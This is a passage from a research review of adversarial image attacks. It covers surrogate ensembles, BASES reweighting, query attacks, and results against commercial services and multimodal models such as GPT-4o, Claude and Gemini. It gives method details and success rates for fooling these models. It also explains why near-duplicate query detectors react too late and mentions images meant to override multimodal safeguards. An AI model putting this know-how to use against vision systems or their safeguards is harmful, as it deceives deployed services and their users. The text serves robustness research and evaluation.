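| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.41 | −0.1 |

After the first query, the victim's logit for another label is still 1.2 higher than its logit for the target label. Query 2 raises A's weight and query 3 lowers it. Lowering it works better, so the attack keeps the weights from query 3 and moves on to B. Lowering B's weight as well leaves C with the largest share, and the victim outputs the target label. As written in the paper, the algorithm compares the two new images only with each other, so if queries 2 and 3 had both given a loss above 1.2, the attack would still have adopted the better of the two.

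### Success after one query and after fifty

Cai and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 photographs from the 2017 competition, with a budget of 16/255, 20 surrogates and at most 50 queries per image. Against VGG-19, the attack succeeded on the first query for 54% of images and within 50 queries for 96%. The table compares BASES with three other attacks that combine surrogates with queries, which were allowed up to 500 queries per image. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

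| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 95.9%, 3.0 | 99.4%, 1.8 | 99.7%, 1.8 |
| GFCS | 89.1%, 101 | 95.2%, 76 | 92.9%, 86 |
| TREMBA | 89.2%, 92 | 90.5%, 70 | 85.1%, 100 |
| Equal weights, then Square Attack | 64.7%, 34 | 83.8%, 25 | 84.3%, 25 |

GFCS had the same 20 surrogates as BASES and tries the gradient of one surrogate at a time on the victim. TREMBA trains a network to generate perturbations and then searches over that network's inputs. It used only four surrogates. When BASES also used four, it was ahead of TREMBA for small numbers of queries, but TREMBA could overtake it with more queries. The attack in the last row starts from the first image that BASES sends and continues with the Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and uses no surrogates. The averages leave out images on which an attack failed. Counting each failure as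 50 queries would raise the average for BASES against VGG-19 from 3.0 to about 4.9, still far below the others.

Using more surrogates raised the success rate. With four, the rate was low against all three victims at first but rose quickly with further queries. With ten, it reached 98% against DenseNet-121, and with 20 it reached 100% against the same model in a test on 100 photographs. But the larger ensembles also contained models more closely related to the victims. The six models that the researchers added to the first four included DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101, so resemblance may explain part of the gain. Each query also takes longer to compute with more surrogates. On the researchers' graphics card, it took 2.4 seconds with four and about 18 seconds with 20.

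The same search can hide objects from detectors. With two surrogate detectors, it hid stop signs from three other detectors in 74% to 86% of photographs, and with three surrogates it did so in 95% to 100%.

It is less clear how much of the improvement after the first query comes from the weights. With 20 surrogates, the average weight is 0.05, and Cai and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.005. An attack that succeeds on its third query has changed one weight by about a tenth of its value. Fifty queries allow only 24 such changes, roughly one per surrogate. Values of $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.02 gave similar results.

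The algorithm carries the perturbation forward, so later images have also had more attack steps on the surrogates. Small changes in weight can matter because they can reverse the sign of the fused gradient wherever the surrogates' gradients nearly cancel. The researchers also mapped the victim's loss over the weights of three surrogates and found that, for many images, some weightings fooled the victim and others did not. But they did not test equal weights with the same number of steps and attempts, a comparison that would separate the effect of reweighting from the effect of trying more often.

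### Victims that return only labels

BASES needs the victim's scores because a small change in the weights often leaves the label unchanged, which gives the search nothing to compare. For victims that return only a label, Cai and colleagues ran the search on VGG-19, a stand-in whose scores they could see. They saved the images from every step and sent them to the real victim one at a time until one worked.

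On 100 photographs, this reached the target label almost every time on five victims, including ResNet-34 and ConvNeXt-Base. Against ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, success rose from 18% to 63%. The real victims' outputs did not influence these images, so much of the benefit must come from making several different attempts.

The researchers also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. They ran an untargeted attack on 100 photographs that the service labelled correctly, using 20 surrogates and a budget of 12/255. The attack succeeded on 91% of them with an average of 2.9 queries, compared with the eight that the TREMBA paper reported for a similar test.

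For each image, the service returned a list of labels, usually the ten most probable in order. The paper does not explain how the search computed a loss from this list. It counted any change in the top label as a success, so a change from "butterfly" to "insect" would count. This rule is generous because the service's labels range from general objects to particular species. The result therefore shows that the top label was easy to change in 2022, but not that an attacker could choose the new one.

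### Surrogates as starting points

Suya and colleagues used surrogates to choose the starting point for a query attack, without reweighting them. Their hybrid attack first makes an adversarial example on an ensemble of local models and sends it to the victim. If the example fails, the attack queries the victim to estimate its gradient, starting from the failed example instead of the original photograph. It still measures the perturbation budget from the original. The idea is that an example that fools several surrogates may lie close to the region that would fool the victim.

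They tested this with two methods of estimating gradients, AutoZOOM and NES, and chose the least likely class as the target. The table gives the average number of queries per successful example, including those that transferred immediately.

| Victim's task and method | Direct transfer | Start from original | Start from surrogates' example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 |
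| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 |
| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet, NES | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, much of the saving comes from examples that transferred directly and needed one query. For MNIST images that did not transfer, the failed examples still reduced the queries AutoZOOM needed from 3,248 to 770.

On ImageNet the savings were 32% and 23%. According to the paper's text, the saving was at least one third for every attack on an ordinary network, but the paper's own numbers do not support this. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, a similar combination did much worse than BASES, although they allowed only 500 queries, which is few for a method that searches over pixels.

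Suya and colleagues also considered attackers who can choose which photographs to attack. On ImageNet, an attacker who needed only ten successes out of 100 photographs used over 70% fewer queries by attacking the most promising ones first than by attacking them in random order.

### Surrogates as a source of directions

Many query attacks try random changes to the image and keep those that help. Most random changes to pixels barely affect a network's output, so they waste queries. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, use surrogates to find changes that do affect it. Their method, output-diversified sampling, draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each class. With these numbers as the vector $u$ and a surrogate's logits as $f(x)$, the direction to try is

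$$v = \frac{\nabla_x\,(u \cdot f(x))}{\|\nabla_x\,(u \cdot f(x))\|_2}.$$

A step along $v$ raises some of the surrogate's logits and lowers others, and it usually has a similar effect on the victim. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, such steps spread the victim's outputs about ten times as widely as random steps of the same length do.

Tashiro and colleagues used these directions in SimBA, an attack that first tries adding a direction to the image, then tries subtracting it instead, and keeps either change if it raises the victim's loss. With four surrogates, the average number of queries fell from 909 to 242 for untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 for targeted ones.

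The directions also work when the victim returns only labels. The Boundary Attack starts from an image with a wrong label and moves it towards the original photograph while keeping the label wrong. To test how the number of surrogates affects the attack, the researchers trained five ResNet-18 networks on 100 ImageNet classes that did not appear among the attacked photographs. The table shows the median L2 distance from the original after 10,000 queries, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Lower is better.

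| Surrogates | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 27.05 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 20.46 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 13.78 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 11.14 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 9.64 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 8.39 |

Even one surrogate that was not trained on the relevant classes helped considerably. Adding more surrogates helped most in targeted attacks. Tashiro and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, though the fourth surrogate made the untargeted result slightly worse. The attack uses one randomly chosen surrogate per query, so adding more does not slow it down.

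Adding weaker surrogates to an ensemble can make it less effective. In the tests with SimBA, an ensemble of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 needed slightly fewer queries than one that also included VGG-19 and MobileNetV2.

### When no surrogate resembles the victim

Reweighting can only produce images optimised against some weighted mixture of the surrogates. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested BASES as an untargeted attack with ten ordinary surrogates and a budget of 4/255. It fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 with 81.1% of the images but an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with only 2.8%. In a test where BASES fooled the ordinary network 99.6% of the time, doubling the number of queries raised its success against the adversarially trained one only from 13.8% to 14.1%.

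Using adversarially trained surrogates raised the attack's success rate against a strongly defended Swin-L transformer from 1.3% to 12.6%, but lowered it against an ordinary ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%. An attacker who does not know how the victim was trained might therefore want both adversarially and ordinarily trained surrogates.

Tashiro and colleagues tried this against an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101. SimBA averaged 2,824 queries with no surrogate, 4,337 with an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate, and 1,066 with an adversarially trained ResNet-152. With both surrogates it averaged 1,304, so adding the unsuitable ResNet-50 to the ResNet-152 did little harm.

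An attacker can also change the surrogates themselves. Suya and colleagues retrained their local models on the labels from their queries, but did not find this generally useful. LeBA, an attack described in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), keeps updating its surrogate using the victim's outputs. Cai and colleagues judge that such updates bring only very slight improvements.

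*Contract And Conquer* (2026) goes further and trains a surrogate to reproduce the victim's answers on a set of images that includes the one under attack. It alternates between this training and running the momentum attack on the surrogate. The method resembles the substitute training of Papernot and colleagues, applied to one image at a time. It needs the victim's answer for every image in the training set.

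### Query limits and near-duplicate images

A limit of fifty queries per image would stop most attacks that estimate gradients, but BASES seldom needs that many. With a limit of one query, BASES becomes an ordinary transfer attack, which still reached the target label on 54% of images against VGG-19 and 76% against DenseNet-121.

A defender can also keep a record of recent queries and look for nearly identical images. BASES produces such images, since with a perturbation budget of 16, no two of its queries for one photograph differ by more than 32 in any pixel value. If the defender blocked the second near-duplicate, the attack would succeed only as often as its first query does. A detector that waits for dozens of similar images would usually act too late, because the attack averages two or three queries.

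Blocking at the second image would also affect ordinary users who upload the same photograph twice or several taken in quick succession. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) cites Blacklight, a 2022 defence against query-based attacks, and a paper whose title describes such defences as "Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks". Cai and colleagues did not test BASES against a detector, so its success rates apply to victims that answer every query.

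## Results against commercial image services

Most of the victim models so far were public networks that the researchers ran themselves, and nearly all were trained on the same ImageNet classes as the surrogates. A company that sells image recognition keeps its model and training data private and chooses its own labels, so the attacker can't tell how closely the victim resembles any surrogate. This makes a commercial service a harder and more realistic test.

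### The Clarifai trial

Liu and colleagues (2016) ended their five-network experiment with a test on Clarifai, a commercial image service. They first sent it their 100 original photographs and judged the labels it returned to be correct. They then sent 400 adversarial images, 200 made using VGG-16 alone and 200 made using four networks together (VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101). Each set of 200 contained 100 targeted and 100 untargeted images.

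Most of the untargeted images fooled Clarifai, whichever surrogates they came from. The paper gives figures only for the targeted ones.

| Surrogates for the targeted images | Labels irrelevant to the photograph | Labels close to the target |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% |

Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge each result subjectively instead of checking for the target label. Clarifai labelled an image of a pug, altered towards "sea lion", as "sea seal", "ocean", "head", "sea" and "cute". Such examples may be less convincing than they look, because the paper lists Clarifai's rarest labels first and shows only five. More common labels that still fitted the dog could have been further down the list.

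The images made with the four networks were also more distorted than those made with VGG-16, with an RMSD of 30.7 compared with 23.6. This probably explains little of the gap between 18% and 2%, because extra distortion had hardly helped single-surrogate images reach the target on the researchers' own networks. It could explain more of the gap between 76% and 57%, because a badly distorted image can lose its correct label without moving towards any particular wrong one.

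ResNet-152, which was held out when the images were made, gave the images from the four networks their exact target label 38% of the time. Clarifai's labels matched the target less than half as often, even though a similar label counted as a match.

### Cloud services, face recognition and Bard

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger study of cloud vision services and found that no surrogate architecture was best in every case. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) alters people's own portraits, using an ensemble of face-recognition networks as surrogates, so that commercial services fail to match them to other pictures of the same person. Both studies used pure transfer attacks, whereas Cai and colleagues later sent Google Cloud Vision several images per photograph.

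In 2023, researchers attacked Google's chatbot Bard, which could describe uploaded pictures. They combined the common-weakness attack with SSA, which alters an image's frequencies. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, report that the attack had a 22% success rate and that Bard rejected 5% of the images.

### From classifiers to image encoders

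Bard and its successors are multimodal models that take images and text and answer in free text. Such a model usually contains an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A language model then uses the embedding to write the answer. Ordinary classifiers instead choose from a fixed list of labels, so an attacker who uses them as surrogates is relying on a rather different kind of system from the target.

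Classifiers can still work as surrogates against commercial models. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) describes an attack with a single vision transformer as its surrogate. The researchers asked each victim model whether the altered image was a photo of the target. The attack succeeded on 27 of 100 images with GPT-4o and on 45 with Claude 3.5. This test is easier for the attacker than asking for a description, because the question names the target. Liu and colleagues (2024) tried the adversarial examples from their 64 classifiers on three open multimodal models, which resisted them better than ordinary classifiers had.

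Attackers have since moved to surrogates that resemble the victim's image encoder. The usual choice is CLIP, a family of public models trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP's training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings, so pictures of similar things also tend to have similar embeddings. Zhao, Pang and colleagues used CLIP as a surrogate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). An attacker can alter an image so that its embedding moves towards that of a target sentence or a target picture, and Li and colleagues (2025) credit the 2023 paper with showing that a picture is the better target.

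With encoders $f_1, \dots, f_K$, an original photograph $x_0$ and a target picture $x_{tar}$, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(f_k(x),\, f_k(x_{tar})\big).$$

For example, if the target picture shows a cat, the attack alters a photograph of a bridge until every encoder maps it close to the cat picture.

This is loss fusion applied to embeddings. Averaging the embeddings themselves would make no sense, because the third number in one encoder's embedding is unrelated to the third number in another's. The cosine also avoids the scale problem of logit fusion, since doubling all of an encoder's outputs changes neither the cosine nor its gradient.

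The objective pulls on an embedding's direction in proportion to the sine of its angle to the target. The sine is 0.98 at a cosine of 0.2 and 0.60 at a cosine of 0.8, so an encoder that lags behind gets about 1.6 times the pull of one that is nearly fooled. This correction is much milder than that of cross-entropy, which gave the lagging surrogate in the earlier example ten times the pull of the other one.

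### Twelve encoders against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5

Liu and colleagues (2024) used this objective with 12 CLIP-type encoders, 11 vision transformers and one ConvNeXt. Seven were trained on the same set of captioned images, LAION-2B. The researchers kept the attack and the five target categories from their classifier experiment. They prompted each victim model to describe the altered image and used a GPT-4 model to judge whether the description mentioned the target.

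| Victim and budget | Cat | Car | Ship | Deer | Bird | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8/255 | 58% | 22% | 57% | 40% | 56% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, 16/255 | 99% | 52% | 91% | 89% | 97% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5, 8/255 | 56% | 18% | 41% | 37% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5, 16/255 | 91% | 42% | 79% | 74% | 80% | 73% |

At the larger budget, the success rate on GPT-4o is over 90% for three of the five targets, but the mean is 86%, below the "over 90%" claimed in the abstract. The means for Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (78%) are also below the "over 80%" that the introduction claims for the other commercial models.

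"Car" was the hardest target for all nine victim models, with attacks succeeding 42% to 55% of the time at a perturbation limit of 16/255. Because the rates are so similar across models, the cause is probably the target picture or the judge's question rather than how any one model recognizes cars.

A description counts as a success here even if it also names the object in the original photograph or mentions that the picture looks strange. The researchers also used a stricter count that excluded any description mentioning noise, poor quality or modification. Success rates under this count were about ten points lower at a budget of 8/255. They report the stricter count only for that budget, though noise is easier to notice at 16/255.

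As with classifiers, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of encoders.

### Three encoders and a lower bar

In March 2025, Li and colleagues reported similar rates with only three CLIP encoders. At each step, their method, M-Attack, compares a different random crop of the altered photograph with the target. The crops overlap, so the perturbation has to carry recognisable content in many parts of the picture. When they compared whole images instead, the altered image got closer to the target's embedding on the surrogates but transferred worst, another case of overfitting.

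The victim model described both the altered image and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack counted as a success if the score was above 0.3. On this scale, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean that the descriptions share a general theme but are not very similar.

At a budget of 16/255, M-Attack passed this bar on 95% of 100 photographs with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and on 94% with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The rate was 78% for Gemini 2.0, 29% for Claude 3.5 and 37% for Claude 3.7. The researchers compared it with the attack from the Bard study on three models, and the Bard attack reached no more than 9% on any of them. At 8/255, M-Attack succeeded on 82% of the photographs with GPT-4o and 5% with Claude 3.5.

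A second test with 1,000 photographs shows how much these rates depend on the bar.

| Similarity required | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |

M-Attack often made GPT-4o describe something related to the target, and in about a quarter of cases something nearly the same as the target. Hand-labelled keywords gave similar results. GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least a quarter of the target's keywords for 82% of the images and all of them for 13%.

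Claude 3.5 resisted M-Attack far better than the 12-encoder attack, but the number of encoders may not be the reason, because the two studies used different attacks and targets. Getting a model to mention a bird is also much easier than getting it to produce a description that matches one particular picture.

### Newer models in 2026

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is the most recent comparison and tests M-Attack and several successors on ten commercial models, with 1,000 photographs, a budget of 16/255 and a required similarity of 0.5. FOA-Attack, from 2025, also matches the embeddings of individual image patches. M-Attack-V2 compares several crops per step. MPCAttack adds two other kinds of surrogate, DINOv2 (an encoder trained without captions) and InternVL3-1B (a small multimodal model). O-Attack is the researchers' own method.

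| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Mean of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3 | 29.1% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 36.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 3 | 35.0% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 46.5% | 76.4% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| MPCAttack | 5 | 43.5% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 64.6% |
| O-Attack | 3 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 77.1% |

The paper calls all ten victims frontier models, but some seem to be smaller versions. Its source for Gemini 3.1 is the documentation of Flash-Lite, a light model in that series, and its source for Claude 4.6 is the Sonnet system card.

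M-Attack's success rates suggest that GPT models have become harder to attack and Claude models easier. With the same encoders, budget and required similarity, it succeeded on 61% of images with GPT-4o in 2025 and on 29% with GPT-5.4. On Claude, its success rate rose from 5.5% with version 3.5 to 43% with version 4.6. The two research groups may have used different judges and target pictures, which could explain part of the change.

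*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested old and new OpenAI models together, which allows a cleaner comparison between them. With a required similarity of 0.8, M-Attack succeeded 22.4% of the time on GPT-4o, close to the 23.4% Li and colleagues found, but only 2.1% of the time on GPT-5.4. Its success rate was 9.3% on Claude 4.6 and 13.2% on Claude 4.7, compared with the earlier 1.7% on Claude 3.5. GPT models have evidently become harder to fool with this attack, while Claude models have probably become easier to fool.

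Better attacks have partly reversed the decline. PRAF-Attack, which the same paper introduces, uses the same five surrogates as MPCAttack and reached 17.7% on GPT-5.4 and 30.7% on Claude 4.7 at that strict level.

### How O-Attack uses its three encoders

O-Attack differs from earlier attacks mainly in matching the target at several late layers of each encoder, rather than only at the final embedding. Nie and colleagues chose this approach after comparing how two CLIP encoders and two open multimodal models arrange the same pictures relative to one another. They found that some layers shortly before the last were more alike across models than the last layers were. O-Attack also uses captions, steering the image towards a description of the target and away from a description of the original.

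At every step, the attack randomly switches off parts of the encoders to create a new variant of each, much as Ghost Networks does with classifiers. Without these variants, average success on six of the commercial models fell from 81.4% to 71.2%.

The attack then penalises uneven similarity across the surrogates. It maximises $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarity over all encoders and crops, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For example, three encoders with similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.08, so with $\lambda = 1$ the score is 0.62. Three similarities of 0.7 have the same mean but score 0.70. The penalty therefore discourages fooling two encoders thoroughly while neglecting the third, which a plain average allows.

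O-Attack's lead may be overstated, because Nie and colleagues compared four schedules for the random switching on the same six victims they used to report the result. The schedule they chose reached 81.4%, while the other three reached between 72.7% and 75.8%. An attacker who could not test schedules on the victims might well have picked one of those three. Even the worst schedule did better than MPCAttack, which averaged 69.7% on the same victims.

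The full O-Attack compares ten crops per step and takes about 245 seconds per image on one graphics card, while MPCAttack takes about 79 seconds. With three crops, O-Attack takes 86 seconds, but its average falls to 71.7%, only two points above MPCAttack's.

A smaller budget still weakens every attack. At 8/255, O-Attack averaged 47.7% on the six models and M-Attack 12.2%. O-Attack reached 52% on GPT-5.4 and 40% on Claude 4.6.

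The researchers also asked the six models questions about 300 altered photographs, using questions like those in a standard visual question set with known answers. This test needs no similarity score. Average accuracy was 60.7% on the original photographs, 29.3% after M-Attack and 16.1% after O-Attack. A wrong answer shows only that the model misinterpreted the photograph, not that it recognized the target.

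Longer reasoning did not protect the victim models. O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images when GPT-5.5 answered directly and on 70% when it reasoned at length first. In the 2025 tests, o1 and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 did about as badly as their ordinary counterparts. Li and colleagues (2025) suggest that such models reason only in text and share their vision components with the ordinary versions. If the encoder has already represented a bridge as something close to a cat, further reasoning about its output may not recover what the image showed.

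### One encoder or several

Two of these studies varied only the number of encoders in the attack. Li and colleagues (2025) report that M-Attack's success fell by 40% when they removed the ensemble. They also left out one encoder at a time. The number in each encoder's name is the size in pixels of the patches it cuts the image into. Success again means a similarity above 0.3, on 100 photographs.

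| Encoders | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without ViT-g/14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

Removing ViT-B/32 from the ensemble barely changed the attack's success rate on GPT-4o and Gemini, but reduced it to almost zero on Claude. The researchers think that large patches preserve the target's overall shape and small ones its details, and that Claude 3.5 depended more on shape. Someone who had tested only on GPT-4o would have discarded the encoder that mattered most for Claude. Replacing another CLIP encoder with BLIP-2, a different kind of model, raised the success rate on GPT-4o and Gemini but lowered it on Claude.

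Nie and colleagues varied the number of encoders in O-Attack and averaged the results over their six commercial victims.

| Encoders | Average success |
|---|---|
| One | 60.0% |
| Two | 70.3% or 74.9%, depending on the pair |
| Three | 81.4% |
| Four | 82.2% |

Going from one encoder to three added 21 points, and the fourth added less than one. The fourth was a second ViT-B/32 trained on different data, so it may have been too similar to the first to add much. It's also possible that any fourth encoder would have added little, and testing one of a different design would help distinguish the two explanations.

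O-Attack with one encoder also did better than M-Attack and FOA-Attack with three, which averaged 39.7% and 46.2% on the same victims. The ensemble can still matter, because O-Attack's random switching and extra layers already turn one encoder into many virtual surrogates. But the number of encoders is a poor guide to an attack's strength unless the rest of the method stays the same.

Most attacks published since the 12-encoder study use small ensembles. FRA-Attack, from *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), uses three CLIP encoders, and *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses one. Nobody has yet run O-Attack with a dozen encoders, so it is unclear whether a large ensemble would still improve the newer methods much.

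## How far the reported success rates can be trusted

A success rate depends on both the attack and how researchers test it: which photographs they count, which victim models they attack, which baseline they try to beat and who decides whether an image has worked. Several groups have therefore rerun published attacks under common conditions. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers ten methods. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 30 in a benchmark called TA-Bench, and the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues is larger still. The rerun results often differ from those in the original papers and sometimes from one another.

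### Which images count

Four common ways of counting can give four different success rates for the same attack. Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs, 90 of which then fool the surrogate. The victim model classified 80 of the originals correctly. After the attack, it misclassifies 30 of those 80 and 18 of the other 20, so the success rate is 48% over all the photographs but 37.5% over those it originally classified correctly. The victim's answer changed on 40 photographs, which gives a rate of 40%. Of the 90 that fooled the surrogate, the victim misclassifies 46, or about 51%.

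| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Victim is wrong | All 100 images | 48% |
| Victim is wrong | The 80 it first got right | 38% |
| Victim's answer has changed | All 100 images | 40% |
| Victim is wrong | The 90 that fooled the surrogate | 51% |

Wang and colleagues use the first definition. TA-Bench includes only photographs that all its main victims classify correctly, which is close to the second. *BlackboxBench* (2023) uses the third, and *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses the fourth.

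Whether a success rate counts images that the victim already misclassified matters most for victims that make many mistakes without an attack. In the 2026 review, averaging four surrogates has a 43.4% success rate against an adversarially trained network, hardly more than a single gradient-sign step. If that network misclassified 35% of the photographs before they were altered and still misclassifies them afterwards, the attack caused errors on only 8.4 of every 65 photographs that the network had classified correctly, or 13%.

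Smaller details also affect the reported success rates. Victim models usually resize and crop an image before classifying it, but many papers skip this step. Restoring it in TA-Bench raised the victims' average accuracy under a plain iterated attack from 86.2% to 87.8%. Wang and colleagues point out that some studies never save their adversarial examples as ordinary image files, so the pixel values are not rounded as they would be in a saved image. They also note that a widely used software library now supplies more robust weights for its ResNets, so attacks on "ResNet-50" in two papers may have targeted different networks.

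### A better optimiser reverses a ranking

In TA-Bench, changing the optimiser changes how several attacks rank. Li and colleagues made untargeted examples on a ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, and tested them on nine other networks. They compared four ways of preparing the surrogate, first with the plain iterated attack and then with a stronger optimiser. The stronger optimiser adds random noise, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. It alters only one copy of the image per step. The table shows the nine networks' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

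| Surrogate | Plain iterated attack | Stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 87.8% | 35.7% |
| Adversarially trained (RFA) | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| Fine-tuned to push examples away from ordinary images (DRA) | 48.6% | 51.1% |
| Weights collected during further training (LGV) | 74.8% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned, with noise on the weights (MoreBayesian) | 63.4% | 27.1% |

With the plain attack, RFA and DRA succeed far more often than the other surrogates. With the stronger optimiser, both do worse than an unmodified ResNet-50, and LGV and MoreBayesian do best. Testing only the plain attack would therefore have led to recommending the wrong surrogates. The result also limits the case for adversarially trained surrogates, since their advantage against ordinary networks, the only victims tested, disappeared with the stronger optimiser.

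MoreBayesian comes from the same research group as the benchmark, so its first-place ranking warrants some caution. The group also tuned every method's settings on the networks that later served as victims, which a real attacker could not do. They then tested 15 more networks and reported nearly the same conclusions.

A method's higher success rate can also come from extra computation rather than a better idea. Variance tuning uses 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. When Li and colleagues gave a simple baseline the same kind of noise and the same number of gradients, the baseline did better. The same happened with two other methods that average over altered copies. Most of the benefit of these methods probably comes from the averaging, as it seems to for SVRE.

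### Ensemble attacks in the 2026 review

For the ensemble attacks, Wang and colleagues used four convolutional surrogates: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3. They attacked 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Their overall averages cover 13 networks, but four of these are the surrogates. The last two columns of the table average their results over only the unseen victims, four transformers and five defended models.

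| Attack | All 13 networks | Unseen transformers | Defended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.8% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| Common-weakness attack | 59.7% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| MoreBayesian | 74.1% | 71.0% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues' results hardly support their conclusion that methods which adjust weights or gradients outperform plain averaging. Of the four methods they cite (AdaEA, SVRE, SMER and the common-weakness attack), only AdaEA has a higher overall average than plain averaging, by 0.3 points, and the common-weakness attack is well below it. MoreBayesian has a large lead, but it fine-tunes its surrogates first, so the lead isn't evidence of a better way to combine them.

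The original papers could still be right despite the smaller gains in this test. SVRE gained almost ten points against unseen convolutional networks, but this test has no ordinary convolutional victims. The common-weakness attack had already done worse than momentum alone against transformers when all its surrogates were ResNets. SMER had a large lead in the tests by Zou and colleagues, where two of the surrogates were transformers. The safest conclusion is that these methods help with some combinations of surrogates and victims, and that plain averaging is hard to beat when every surrogate is convolutional and the victim is not.

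The review's result for Ghost Networks is less reliable. The attack supposedly used all four surrogates, yet it succeeded 99.3% of the time on ResNet-50 and only 51.6% on Inception v3. That pattern suggests the attack used only ResNet-50, so its low average of 43.9% can't be fairly compared with the other attacks' averages.

An attack that uses one surrogate can also beat an attack that uses four. OPS, which combines random image transformations with random perturbations, used only ResNet-50 and fooled the four transformers between 90.6% and 97.1% of the time. Plain averaging over four networks fooled them between 32.2% and 67.5% of the time. The review gives no computing times for either attack, and Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different categories of attack, because an attacker can combine them. Even so, showing that an ensemble beats a weak single-surrogate attack does not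 show that the attacker needs an ensemble.

Including the surrogates in the average distorts the targeted results even more. Over all 13 networks, plain averaging reached the target label on 26.2% of images, compared with 9.6% for SVRE. Nearly all of plain averaging's successes were on the four convolutional networks. It stayed below 1% on every transformer, where SVRE averaged 3.9%, so SVRE does better when the surrogates are left out.

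Surrogate ensembles have also had little success with images meant to override a multimodal model's safeguards. A 2024 study found that such images mostly did not transfer. Later attacks have succeeded in changing how a model describes a photograph, but they do not show that images meant to override safeguards now transfer any better.

### Victims that change the order

Yu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on 18 networks, including transformers, spiking networks (whose units send brief pulses) and dynamic networks, which process a reduced image first and then selected regions. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, an attack that optimises over shifted copies of the image fooled VGG-16 31.2% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine attacks they ran on that surrogate. Against one of the dynamic networks, the same attack had the highest rate of the nine, at 23.7%, while the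 plain iterated attack reached 7.7%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that researchers had overestimated transfer by testing mostly on convolutional networks, and that no single adversarial example fooled every popular model. The best of the nine attacks fooled ViT-L/16, a large transformer, with only 4.8% of the images. These findings are now out of date for single-surrogate attacks, as the results for OPS show. But it still makes sense to count how many victim models each image fools, as they propose, in addition to measuring average success. In their strictest test, an image succeeds only if it fools every victim.

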